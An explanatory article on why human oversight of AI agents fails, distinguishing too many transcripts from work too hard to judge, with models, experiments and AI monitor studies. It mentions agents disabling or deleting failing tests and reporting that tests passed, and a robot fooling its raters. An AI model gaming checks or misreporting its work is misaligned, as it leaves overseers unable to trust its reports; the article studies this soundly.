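# Too many transcripts or too hard to judge: two limits on human oversight of AI agents

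## What are the two limits on overseeing AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps with little human help. A person gives an instruction, such as "fix this bug", and the agent reads files, runs programs and uses the results to choose each next step. The software around the model records the run in a transcript, which contains the instructions, any reasoning the model wrote out, every tool call with its result, and the final output.

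The overseer is the person who decides, with or without AI help, whether the agent's work is acceptable. An overseer of coding agents looks for mistakes, such as a security hole, and for misconduct, such as disabling a failing test so that the code appears to work. The output alone often doesn't show how the agent produced it, so the overseer needs the transcript.

Oversight can fail because there are too many transcripts to read, or because the work in them is too hard for the overseer to judge. The first limit is easy to see in the figures that AI companies have published about themselves, which Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) collected in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Its automated monitors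 flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. People review about 50 of the flagged transcripts, which is at most one in a million of all transcripts. Published figures for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding transcripts went on to further review.

These percentages measure only coverage, not whether reviewers judge the 50 transcripts correctly. The 50 reach a person only after automated filtering, so each probably deserves more attention than a random transcript.

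### One engineer and 1,000 transcripts

If a company's coding agents produce 1,000 transcripts a week and a security engineer has 40 hours to read them, she can spend an average of 2.4 minutes on each, enough to skim the final output and little more.

Suppose the agents write ordinary web applications, a field she knows thoroughly. She spots any vulnerability in a transcript when she reads it closely, which takes her an hour, so she can read 40 transcripts a week, or 4% of the total. If ten of the 1,000 contain a vulnerability and she chooses what to read at random, she will find one every two or three weeks on average. She will find none in about two weeks out of three. She misses vulnerabilities only because she doesn't have time to read the other 960 transcripts.

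Her oversight is volume-limited, meaning she could judge any single transcript correctly but cannot examine enough of them. How bad the problem is depends on her oversight budget, which is the 40 hours, and her review time, which is the hour that one transcript needs. Twenty-five engineers of her ability could read every transcript.

Now suppose the agents write code that uses cryptography she does not understand. One transcript contains a routine for signing messages. Each signature needs a fresh secret random number, and the routine draws that number from a slightly uneven source. The code runs, the tests pass and every signature verifies. A cryptographer would recognise that, in some widely used signature schemes, an attacker who collects enough of these signatures can calculate the private key. The engineer sees only a call to a random-number function, so she could spend the entire week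 on this transcript and still approve it.

Here her oversight is competence-limited, meaning she would misjudge the work even with ample time for each transcript. If the company cut her load from 1,000 transcripts to ten, she would still miss the flaw in the signing routine.

Oversight can be volume-limited even with few transcripts, if the reviewer has too little time to judge them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents that act faster than a person can review, and agents that work outside the reviewer's expertise, as obstacles to human supervision. If an agent needs approval within ten seconds, even a competent reviewer can misjudge a single transcript. The case is volume-limited if pausing the agent would prevent her mistakes.

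### The unlimited-time test

The two limits differ in whether unlimited time for each transcript eliminates the overseer's errors. It does for the web applications but not for the signing routine.

The test works only if time is the one thing that changes. The overseer has to be the same person with the same knowledge, reading the same transcript without help from a colleague or an AI system. "Unlimited time" means time to reread the transcript, trace the logic and run the code, but not to spend five years becoming a cryptographer. One could object that learning also takes time, so a lack of skill is just a large shortage of time. Holding the overseer's knowledge fixed sets this objection aside without answering it.

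Even with unlimited time, an overseer can also miss errors because they lack information. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes a simulated robot hand that researchers trained to grasp an object by asking people to rate its attempts. The raters saw flat images of a three-dimensional scene, and the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same as reaching for it. A second camera angle would have helped the raters, but more time would not have, and training in robotics probably would not have helped much. So before concluding that an overseer lacks competence, it is worth checking that the transcript contains the information a competent person would need.

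In practice, the test usually gives a proportion rather than a plain yes or no. Suppose 100 transcripts with one flaw each are scattered among the engineer's usual work. With unlimited time she finds 70 of the flaws, so her detection ceiling is 70%. Working her actual 40 hours a week, she finds three. She misses 67 flaws because she lacks time and the other 30 because she lacks the competence to find them. Most real review jobs are probably limited by both.

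The ceiling depends on both the overseer and the work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar on human oversight, says that effective oversight depends on how detectable the errors are, how well the overseer can identify them, and how well the available interventions work. Changing the overseer can therefore change which limit applies. If a cryptographer reviewed the 1,000 signing routines, the job would become volume-limited, because she could judge any of them but wouldn't have time for most.

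Some tasks may be too hard for any one expert to judge. For these tasks, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses weaker judgements that specialists can still give. A specialist who cannot pick the right answer may be able to rule out a wrong one, and combining many of these exclusions gives an estimate of how often the AI system is correct.

### How "scalable oversight" changed its meaning

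Researchers discuss both limits under one name, "scalable oversight", and the name has shifted from the shortage of time towards the shortage of competence.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists scalable oversight as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. The problem arises when a designer knows the correct objective, or can at least ask a person to evaluate it, but evaluating it often would take too much time or money. The paper's example is a robot that cleans an office. The right measure of its work is how happy the user would be after spending a few hours looking at the result in detail. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so the designer uses signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot trained on that signal may learn to hide a mess under the rug.

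This example shows volume-limited oversight, because the user can judge whether an office is clean but has little time to check. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls this a "limited oversight budget". The main remedy it discusses is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which an agent learning by trial and error sees its true reward on only a small fraction of its attempts and has to work out which easily observed signals predict the reward on the rest. This also assumes that the user judges well, since it makes sense only if those rare judgements are right. The paper describes the same limit for agents that explore, which may take too many actions for people to check, or take them too fast for people to judge.

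Six years later, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined the problem as how to supervise AI systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. It cited the 2016 paper for the idea, but the emphasis had moved from a user who can judge an office in a few hours to one whose abilities fall short of the system's. Its experiments still included the older meaning, since one group of participants lacked knowledge and the other lacked reading time.

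Much of the later research follows the 2022 usage. *Confirmation bias* (2025) says the field aims for protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) even credits the 2016 paper with the question of how to supervise systems that may be more capable than their evaluator. But *READY or Not* (2026), which is about deploying agents in businesses, draws on the scalable-oversight literature for the idea that supervision is a costly resource with a budget. Readers of recent papers have to work out from context which problem the term refers to.

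Two surveys from 2023 separated the problems. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem of scalable oversight to two practical challenges. The first is that frequent human evaluation is expensive, since putting people in the training loop wastes labour and slows training. The second is that complex work is hard to evaluate, however often people check it. The survey's examples are summarising books, generating complex code and predicting the weather.

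Casper and colleagues classify each problem as tractable or fundamental in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this common method, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is then trained to score well on the predictions. They class mistakes that come from "limited time, attention, or care" as tractable because better working conditions and quality checks can reduce them. They class the inability to evaluate difficult tasks as fundamental because people can give poor feedback on hard examples "even given perfect information and extended time", a criterion very close to the unlimited-time test.

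As evidence, Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors although they had no time limit. The result suggests that people can't catch anywhere near all the critical errors, even on a task that sounds easy. It may understate what people can catch, because the checkers may not have taken all the time they needed. Casper and colleagues also note that evaluators are often paid a fixed amount per example, which rewards cutting corners.

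Their split also fits the two limits less neatly than the labels suggest. By "fundamental" they mean that no version of RLHF can fully solve the problem, so a different method might. They call the distinction soft, and they describe mistakes from lack of time as a marginal case because such mistakes never vanish entirely. They also class the trade-off between the cost and the quality of human feedback as fundamental, though it is a matter of budget. Their category of tasks too hard to evaluate includes work that people could judge after extensive research. At least some of that work is volume-limited by the unlimited-time test.

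With agents now writing most of the code at several AI companies, the 2016 problem has returned. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) compare the 2016 and 2022 definitions and argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output exceeds what experts can understand. They know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output. In the open-source AI projects they analysed, code output rose while human review comments per line fell. This fits their argument, but comment counts measure attention only indirectly and can't show when, or in which fields, the work will become too hard for experts.

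### Why it matters which limit applies

Companies that fall behind on review tend to think first of hiring more reviewers. This would solve the problem for the engineer with the web applications, who would need 25 people working 40 hours each. It may not help with the signing routine, because 25 engineers with the same gap in their training can all read the transcript and approve it. A bigger team helps there only if someone on it knows the cryptography and the transcript reaches that person. Hiring a cryptographer to clear a backlog of web code wastes money, because the company pays a specialist's salary to get, at best, another 40 transcripts read each week.

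The limits also differ in what the overseer can learn from the transcripts she does read. When oversight is volume-limited, the company knows that 960 transcripts went unread, and it can use the 40 careful readings to estimate roughly how many flaws the others contain. If oversight is instead competence-limited, finding no problems in 40 transcripts is no evidence about the signing flaw, and a qualified person has approved each flawed transcript. *READY or Not* warns that human oversight required by a rule can give false assurance when the reviewers are unable to do the checking.

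It is hard to tell from the outside whether oversight failed because there was too much to review or because the work was too hard to judge. Pistillo and colleagues argue that the volume and speed of AI output push reviewers towards rubber-stamping, and they quote a warning from Anthropic that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". A team might not understand a change because nobody had time to read it, or because it was too hard to follow even after careful reading. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search in which Anthropic flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review and found, in August 2026, an incident that dated from January. The delay alone doesn't show whether nobody had looked at the transcript or somebody had looked and missed the problem, although the size of the search makes lack of time the natural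 explanation.

The debate over whether people should still review code has the same ambiguity. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that human review had become the constraint inside the company. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that human review of AI-written code is a dead end, partly because review capacity does not scale and partly because human reviewers are unreliable at catching deep logical bugs. Limited capacity is a reason to choose carefully what people review, but it doesn't make each review less valuable. Reviewers may miss deep bugs because they don't have enough time, so their unreliability could justify taking them out of the process only if they would still miss those bugs with all the time they need.

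## Is the difference one of kind or only of cost?

The unlimited-time test gives the overseer more hours but no more knowledge, which makes a shortage of time and a lack of competence look like different kinds of problem. Buck Shlegeris heads Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), he argues that in practice the difference is mostly one of cost.

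People discussing scalable oversight usually imagine an extremely powerful AI whose actions have subtle properties that humans can't understand. Shlegeris agrees that this case matters but considers another one more central. AIs take many actions, and people would eventually understand any one of them if they investigated for long enough, but they don't have enough time to do that for each. Better oversight techniques would then let experts judge more accurately in the same number of hours, or equally accurately in fewer.

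Some invented numbers show the size of the gap he has in mind. Suppose a project has 1,000 staff who each work 2,000 hours a year, and its agents take ten million actions a year that should be checked. If the project spends a tenth of its staff time on review, each action gets 72 seconds. If all the staff spent a year investigating a single action, it would get two million hours.

Some actions might be so subtle that even two million hours of investigation would not expose the problem. Shlegeris grants that for these, it makes no difference whether one says the project lacks the budget to oversee the action or could never oversee it. But a huge range of actions would take between 72 seconds and two million hours to judge, and the project could judge any one of them but in practice judges few. He thinks much of the risk from AI comes from early transformative models, the first ones powerful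 enough to change society on a large scale, and he expects these not to be much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a model would go undetected if the project spent its whole budget investigating it, but very plausible that the action would go undetected on the ordinary budget for one action.

This judgement about plausibility isn't based on an experiment, and it depends on how far ahead of people the first dangerous models are in the field where they do damage. A project also can't spend its whole budget on examining an action until something has singled that action out, so an action isn't safe just because people could understand it. Shlegeris would probably agree, since he asks for research on how the quality of oversight changes with the resources spent on it, for example when people audit code for backdoors. He also suggests that developers might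 do better with fewer and more expensive human judgements, an idea later taken up in experiments on label budgets. *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* is similarly pessimistic about quantity, predicting that all the available human labour won't be enough to make AI systems robustly safe.

Evidence from patent offices suggests that even qualified reviewers do worse work when they have less time. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites a study of examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Promotion presumably did not make the examiners less skilled, so the lost hours are the most likely explanation.

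Naito writes the constraint on such an institution as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items to review in a period, L is the reviewer time each item needs, and C is the reviewer time available. For the security engineer with 1,000 transcripts, V × L is 1,000 hours a week and C is 40. Even if the problem is only a lack of reviewer time, an institution may not be able to supply enough. Naito calculates that if the load grows by 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays flat, doubling capacity delays the point where load exceeds it by only 2.6 years. The formula is a hypothesis that Naito has not calibrated against real institutions, but the same calculation applies to any load that grows at a compound rate.

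### What it means to understand one action

One commenter on Shlegeris's post objected to the claim that people would eventually understand any particular action, and asked what understanding a single action would mean. The commenter gave the example of a maze-solving AI that turns left at some point, and couldn't see how anyone would understand that turn separately from the AI's plan for the whole maze.

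One reply gave the example of an AI that has to fix a bug, so it writes code, runs tests and submits the change. A person then rates the change and checks it for harm, such as a new vulnerability, and can read the full record of the run to do so. The commenter proposed replacing "actions" with "subproblems" that people understand. The answer was that people only need to know how good the AI's solution to a subproblem is, even if they don't know the best one.

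By this standard the maze is easy, because a person can usually judge the route by where it ends and how long it took. Another commenter had a stricter definition of understanding, in which understanding an action better means knowing more accurately which internal states could have led to it. That may be impossible from a transcript, however long someone spends reading it, because a transcript doesn't record most of what happens inside a model.

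The weaker standard suits an overseer who has to decide whether work is acceptable. But it has a gap, which shows up in the commenter's last attempt at a definition. A person might understand how well a plan solves a problem while assuming, without checking, that the AI did a decent job on the smaller steps. The engineer who approves the flawed signing routine does this when she assumes that the random-number function works.

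### Too few reviews, or reviews that come too late

Shlegeris distinguishes low throughput from high latency. Throughput is too low when the budget doesn't cover enough judgements of a given quality. Latency is too high when the judgements arrive too late to be useful. An agent that must wait for approval before a potentially catastrophic action may become much less efficient, and a model that learns continuously from human judgements learns less well when those judgements are delayed.

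Hiring more engineers increases the number of transcripts reviewed more than it shortens each review. Twenty-five engineers can read all 1,000 transcripts in a week, but each transcript still takes an hour. If an agent needs an answer within ten minutes, 25 engineers will be as late as one, unless they can split the transcript into parts that make sense separately. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for software that AI models build and test, therefore keeps an action out of the approval queue if a competent reviewer would need more time than the decision allows.

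Latency matters because many companies have people check an agent's work often. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. Short runs limit how much an agent can do wrong between checks, but they also make it wait more often.

### Limits that do not yield to time

*A Data‐Limit Account of Release From Masking During Speech‐on‐Speech Listening* uses Norman and Bobrow's distinction between resource-limited and data-limited tasks. Performance on a resource-limited task depends mainly on mental effort, whereas performance on a data-limited task depends mainly on the quality of the information, and extra effort is unlikely to help. A hearing test is data-limited, since concentrating harder won't make a tone below the listener's threshold audible. Most real tasks fall between the two. *Cognitive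 aging and hearing acuity* notes that even in resource-limited tasks, effort improves performance only up to some limit.

Radiology offers some evidence that experts miss things they have looked at. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes work by Kundel and Nodine, who tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. In about 30% of the errors, the radiologist never looked at the nodule. In the other 70%, the radiologist did look at it, for less than 600 milliseconds in about 25% of all errors and for longer in the remaining 45%.

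These figures do not show how many nodules the radiologists would have missed with unlimited time, because even a one-second look is short. The 600-millisecond cut-off is also crude. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* points out that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so a single cut-off may misclassify errors. The proportions also vary by task. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports that in one form of virtual colonoscopy, readers almost always looked at the abnormality, and most errors were failures to recognise it. The safe conclusion for transcripts is that a reviewer can open the right page and still miss the flaw on it.

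In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) argues mathematically that some failures have nothing to do with effort, for any evaluator, human or machine. Mahran groups everything the evaluator might see so that two items share a group if the evaluator can't tell them apart, and calls this grouping the evaluator's partition. A verdict can depend only on what the evaluator perceives, so every item in a group must receive the same verdict. In symbols, if P(s) is what the evaluator perceives of item s, and P(s) = P(s′), then any verdict computed from P is the same for s and s′.

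Mahran illustrates this with worked solutions to a problem. The reasoning in each is either valid or flawed, and the final answer is a digit from 0 to 9, which makes 20 possible solutions. A judge who reads only the final answer sorts them into ten groups, each with one valid and one flawed solution. A longer marking guide won't separate the pairs if it still covers only the final answer. A second judge who reads only the reasoning would separate each pair, and together the two judges can tell all 20 solutions apart.

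Adding a reviewer therefore helps a team distinguish more only if the newcomer sees a difference that the others miss. Ten more judges who read only the final answer would add nothing. Evaluators also can't find their own blind spots by examining items one at a time, because two items they can't tell apart look like the same item seen twice. They need someone who sees the difference to point it out. Until then, an evaluator's approval looks the same whether or not they can see the flaw.

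The signing routine is a slightly different case. The engineer can tell calls to two random-number functions apart by their names, but she lacks the concept she needs to understand why the difference matters. In Mahran's terms, she draws the distinction, which is necessary but not sufficient for judging the code correctly. Long study might give her the concept, but the unlimited-time test rules that out.

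Mahran's theorem is also weaker against Shlegeris's argument than it first appears. It takes the partition as given and doesn't cover how hard a partition is to change. Researchers have to decide in each study whether a tool counts as part of the evaluator, and a reviewer who runs a statistical test on the random numbers can detect an unevenness that she would never notice by reading them. Real perception is also noisy and graded, as Mahran acknowledges, while in the theory every difference is either visible or invisible. A longer look may well help when a difference is faint.

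*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* gives a more gradual picture. It models the chance of successful oversight as a function of the capabilities of the overseer and the system it oversees. In that model, skill at oversight rises with general capability between a lower plateau, where the overseer is incompetent at the task, and an upper one, where more capability no longer helps. A small gain in general capability would not improve oversight on the lower plateau.

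### Competence depends on who does the reviewing

As the signing routine showed, the detection ceiling depends on the reviewer. Bowman and colleagues base their experimental design on this, choosing tasks that human specialists can do but unaided non-specialists cannot.

This removes much of the apparent conflict between Shlegeris and the unlimited-time test. The test measures what one person would find if her knowledge stayed the same. Shlegeris asks what a project would find, and a project can hire a cryptographer, train its staff or run months of experiments. So when the engineer fails because she lacks the competence, her employer may still be able to succeed by spending more.

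Some work may be beyond every specialist an employer could hire, however much it pays. An employer also hires a specialist only when it knows it needs one. If nobody on the team knows that uneven random numbers are dangerous, the transcript looks to them like ordinary web code, and nobody sends it to a cryptographer even though the project could afford one.

### A simple model with both limits

A formula can show how the two limits combine. The model here is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose a transcript contains one flaw and an expert spends t hours on it. The probability that she finds the flaw is

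p(t) = c(1 − e^(−t/τ))

where c is her detection ceiling and τ is her review time, here the average time she takes to find a flaw that she is able to find. The exponential means that every extra minute gives her the same chance of finding such a flaw if she hasn't found it yet.

In this example, τ is half an hour, an expert in her own field has a ceiling of 0.95, and someone who can recognise only a fifth of the flaws has a ceiling of 0.2.

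| Time per transcript | Flaws found if c = 0.95 | Flaws found if c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 minutes | 7% | 2% |
| 30 minutes | 60% | 13% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 17% |
| 2 hours | 93% | 20% |
| Unlimited | 95% | 20% |

With 2.4 minutes per transcript, both reviewers miss almost all the flaws, so their results look similar. With an hour per transcript, the expert finds 82% of the flaws and the other reviewer finds only 17%. The extra time multiplies both detection rates by about 11, so a large proportional improvement doesn't show that time was the main problem.

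The share of flaws that a reviewer misses is (1 − c) + c·e^(−t/τ). The first term, 1 − c, comes from lack of competence, and more time does not reduce it. The second comes from lack of time and shrinks towards zero as t grows. At 2.4 minutes, the expert misses 5% of flaws for lack of competence and 88% for lack of time. The reviewer with the low ceiling misses 80% for lack of competence and 18% for lack of time.

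The formula also reflects Shlegeris's point about very subtle actions. If τ were 1,000 hours, even the expert with a ceiling of 0.95 would find only about 0.1% of flaws in an hour. A very long review time therefore looks the same as a ceiling near zero at any price the company would pay.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses almost the same curve to model how workers check AI-written drafts. The chance of finding a defect within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time to find it. The formula comes from Koopman's work on search theory in the 1940s. Lijo's version has no ceiling, so a worker who keeps looking always finds the defect eventually. Adding c allows for defects that she would never find.

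The model leaves out a good deal:

- **False alarms.** A reviewer who rejected every transcript would "find" every flaw, and the formula would give her a perfect score. Real reviewers also have to approve sound work.
- **Start-up time.** With 40 hours for 1,000 transcripts, the formula says that skimming them all finds 7% of the flaws, while reading 40 closely finds only 3%. If the expert needs two minutes to work out what each transcript is about, skimming finds about 1% and close reading still finds about 3%. The better strategy depends on a cost that the formula ignores.
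- **The shape of the search.** The exponential suits someone who looks around without a plan. Someone who reads line by line and never goes back would find flaws at a steady rate until she reached the end. *Extension of the visual search models of inspection* derives separate curves for systematic searches with and without overlap.
- **The reviewer's state of mind.** Fatigue and trust change how carefully people look. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated approval requests wear down scrutiny, and that overseers may eventually lose the skills they need. In the model's terms, too many transcripts could lower c.

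Trust also affects how much time a reviewer decides to spend. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When Lijo told it that the error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment is not direct evidence about people, as Lijo points out, but it shows why t may be much smaller than the time a reviewer has.

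### Failures that fit neither limit

As with the simulated robot hand, the evidence that a reviewer needs may be missing from what she sees. Suppose an agent reports that all tests passed, but another agent deleted the failing test in an earlier run. A reviewer who sees only the later transcript can't find the problem, however skilled she is. The company needs to show her the earlier run too, or a log of changes to the test files. Mahran's results suggest that when an agent controls one source of evidence, other sources can expose a false account only where they record how it differs from what happened. A log that the agent can't write to is therefore more useful than a longer explanation from the agent.

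*Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats competence, time and information as separate conditions for effective review, each with its own indicator. For information, it suggests auditing past decisions for fields that were missing when the reviewer decided. A company that measured only its reviewers' skill and speed would overlook this kind of failure.

A reviewer can also have all the evidence and not know what to check it against. Suppose a contract requires a client's data to stay in Europe, and a transcript plainly shows the agent uploading the data to a server in Virginia. An engineer who has never heard of the contract approves the work because the code is correct and the upload succeeded. One sentence about the contract would let her catch the problem, with no extra time or training. AI monitors can fail in a similar way until someone tells them what to compare.

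Naito describes a broader version of this difficulty. Someone checking the output of a general-purpose AI first has to decide whether a passage is a fact, an inference, an opinion, a narrative or a calculation, because each has to be judged by a different standard. Checking a thermometer doesn't require this step, because the checker already knows that the reading is a temperature and what would make it wrong.

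It can be hard to tell whether a reviewer lacks instructions or competence, since a good reviewer often works out for herself what to check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study of 36 people who oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal the particular problem. Some might have needed only better instructions, but others may not have known which checks to run even if told what kind of defect to expect.

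## How can one find out which limit applies?

Asking reviewers why they miss flaws rarely settles which limit applies, because a lack of time and a lack of competence can feel similar to them. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents at work. One complained about the volume of agent-written code. Another understood the code only superficially, having not written it, and had spent a long time working out how to change a font size. Either developer might have needed more time, more knowledge or both.

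Reviewers' confidence is no better a guide. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues studied 36 people who oversaw a coding agent and often missed its hidden defects. Participants handed over defective code in 43 cases, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company that wants to know which limit it faces therefore has to measure what its reviewers find.

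### A diagnostic experiment

The company can plant known flaws in transcripts, vary the reviewers' time and expertise separately, and see which change raises the detection rate. Suppose it wants to know why its web engineers miss flaws in signing code. It collects transcripts of agents writing such code, plants one flaw each in half of them, and leaves the other half sound. It then recruits web engineers and cryptographers to review them. Each reviewer randomly gets ten minutes for some transcripts and two hours for others, and nobody sees the same transcript twice.

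Reviewers have to say where the flaw is and why it matters, since a reviewer who rejects a transcript for the wrong reason hasn't found the flaw. The sound transcripts show how often reviewers raise false alarms. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) proposes a similar test that scores AI reviewers on finding defects, locating them, judging their severity and avoiding false alarms.

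The company can randomly assign how much time reviewers get but not how much expertise they have, so the cryptographers might do better just because they are more careful. To check this, the company can have both groups review ordinary web code as well. If the cryptographers do better on signing code and the web engineers do at least as well on web code, knowledge of the field is the more likely explanation.

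The table shows what the company might see on the signing code. The numbers are invented, and the first three rows follow the detection curve in the previous section.

| Web engineers, 10 minutes | Web engineers, 2 hours | Cryptographers, 10 minutes | Cryptographers, 2 hours | What the web engineers lack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 93% | 27% | 93% | Time |
| 19% | 20% | 92% | 95% | Competence |
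| 6% | 20% | 27% | 93% | Both |
| 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% | Something else, or far more time |

If web engineers lack both the time and the expertise to judge the transcripts, a company that compared them with cryptographers only under its usual time pressure would greatly underestimate what a cryptographer could add. With ten minutes per transcript, cryptographers find 21 percentage points more of the flaws than web engineers do, but with two hours the difference is 73 points.

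The longer time limit also has to be long enough to show where detection levels off. If detection follows the curve, two time limits are enough to estimate the ceiling, provided one is twice the other. With p₁ as the detection rate at the shorter limit and p₂ as the rate at the longer one, the ceiling is

c = p₁² / (2p₁ − p₂)

A group that finds 82% of the flaws in one hour and 93% in two has a ceiling of about 95%. This estimate is useless for very short reviews, because doubling the time almost doubles the detection rate whatever the ceiling is. Suppose a group with the same ceiling would find 7.3% of the flaws in 2.4 minutes and 14.05% in 4.8 minutes. If by luck it found 8% in the shorter time, its estimated ceiling would be 33%.

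One person would need up to 433 hours, or nearly 11 working weeks, to review fifty flawed and fifty sound transcripts for each of the experiment's four combinations. A measured detection rate of 60% would still have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish the rows of the table, but not to detect a modest improvement.

### When neither time nor expertise helps

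If detection stays low in all four combinations, two hours may be far too short, or the experts may come from the wrong field. The transcripts may lack evidence of the flaw, or the reviewers may not know what to compare. The planted flaw may also not be a real flaw.

The company can narrow this down by showing reviewers the flaw afterwards. A cryptographer who agrees at once had the knowledge, so she probably needed more time or better instructions. If she asks to see another file before deciding, the transcript lacked information. If she studies the flaw and still thinks the code is sound, the answer key may be wrong, and somebody should check it.

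Answer keys can be a problem. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets of solutions to hard problems, with the errors marked by experts. For one dataset, clinicians answered 319 multiple-choice medical questions, most of which an earlier GPT-4 model had got wrong. They could search the web and reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question, but individual clinicians agreed with the official answers only 51% to 59% of the time.

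For 97 questions, neither of the two assigned clinicians chose the answer in the official answer key. Recchia and colleagues couldn't tell whether those questions were simply hard, the key was wrong, or clinicians trained in British practice differed from a key based on American practice. The clinicians also saw the model's answer, which was usually wrong and may have swayed them. Some of the apparent errors may not be errors, so the scores don't establish that half an hour and a medical qualification are too little to answer such questions correctly.

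In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) constructed a case where the evidence is provably missing. An AI service handles requests from many customers, and a fault sometimes makes it include one customer's data in its answer to another. An AI monitor reads a single session and decides whether to release the answer. If the answer contains a plausible delivery address, nothing in the session shows whose address it is.

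Xu scores monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of clean sessions they approve and the share of leaks they block. If P₀ is the distribution of clean sessions and P₁ the distribution of sessions with a leak, no monitor that reads one session can score more than

½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁)

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. If leaked addresses look just like genuine ones, TV is 0 and even the best possible monitor scores 50%, the same as tossing a coin. If the service instead gives a blood type as a delivery address, TV is 1 and a 20-line program achieves a perfect score.

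Nine language models averaged only 60.9% on these blatant leaks. Xu then added an instruction to check whether the value was the right kind for the field. Across the seven models tested both ways, the average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the gap to a perfect score. The models evidently could tell a blood type from an address, so most of their shortfall came from not checking. Where TV was 0, the instruction made no difference, as the formula requires.

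Some leaks can't be detected from a single session because the evidence isn't there. To get that evidence, Xu ran the same request again with another customer's data changed. If the answer also changes, it depended on that customer's data. Xu also gave some monitors a rule to compare the two runs. The table shows the monitors' average balanced accuracy.

| What the monitor could see | Without the rule | With the rule |
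|---|---|---|
| One session | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| The session and a second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |

Monitors that had the rule but saw only one session had to imagine the second run, and their version matched the real one 1.2% of the time. The second run was of limited use to monitors without the rule. A company whose reviewers fail in all four combinations could use the same method by giving them added evidence alone, added instructions alone, and then both.

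Xu's results come from AI monitors, and people may respond differently. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are older than the ones companies use now. Newer models may need less help working out what to compare.

### What experiments with human reviewers show

The closest experiments with people did not assign time and expertise independently, so they only partly show which limit applies. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, each participant did six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code for two tasks, code that visibly failed for two, and code with a silent defect for two. A silent defect broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functionality. Participants could read, run and edit the code, and they moved on when the checks passed and they were satisfied. They fixed 28 of the 71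 silent defects.

In one task, the agent's code had to add up members' charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not.

In six of the 43 failures, participants relied on the automatic checks alone, and in 23 they did something generic, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In five they tested for a plausible problem that wasn't the real one. In another five they produced evidence of the defect but misread it. In the last four they recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it.

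The nine cases in which participants had the evidence in front of them suggest a lack of competence. The 29 cases in which participants ran no targeted check are ambiguous, since they may not have known what to test or may not have made the effort.

Success was associated with both time and skill. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. But participants chose how long to spend, and repairing a defect took extra time, so some of the longer times are a result of finding the defect. Participants also rated their own skill, and only six were beginners and seven were advanced programmers.

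Detection also rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen their earlier results. They made extra checks in just over 91% of cases in both halves, but more of the later checks targeted a relevant risk. People don't become much better programmers in one session, so participants had probably learned what kind of trap to expect, although practice with the tasks may also have helped.

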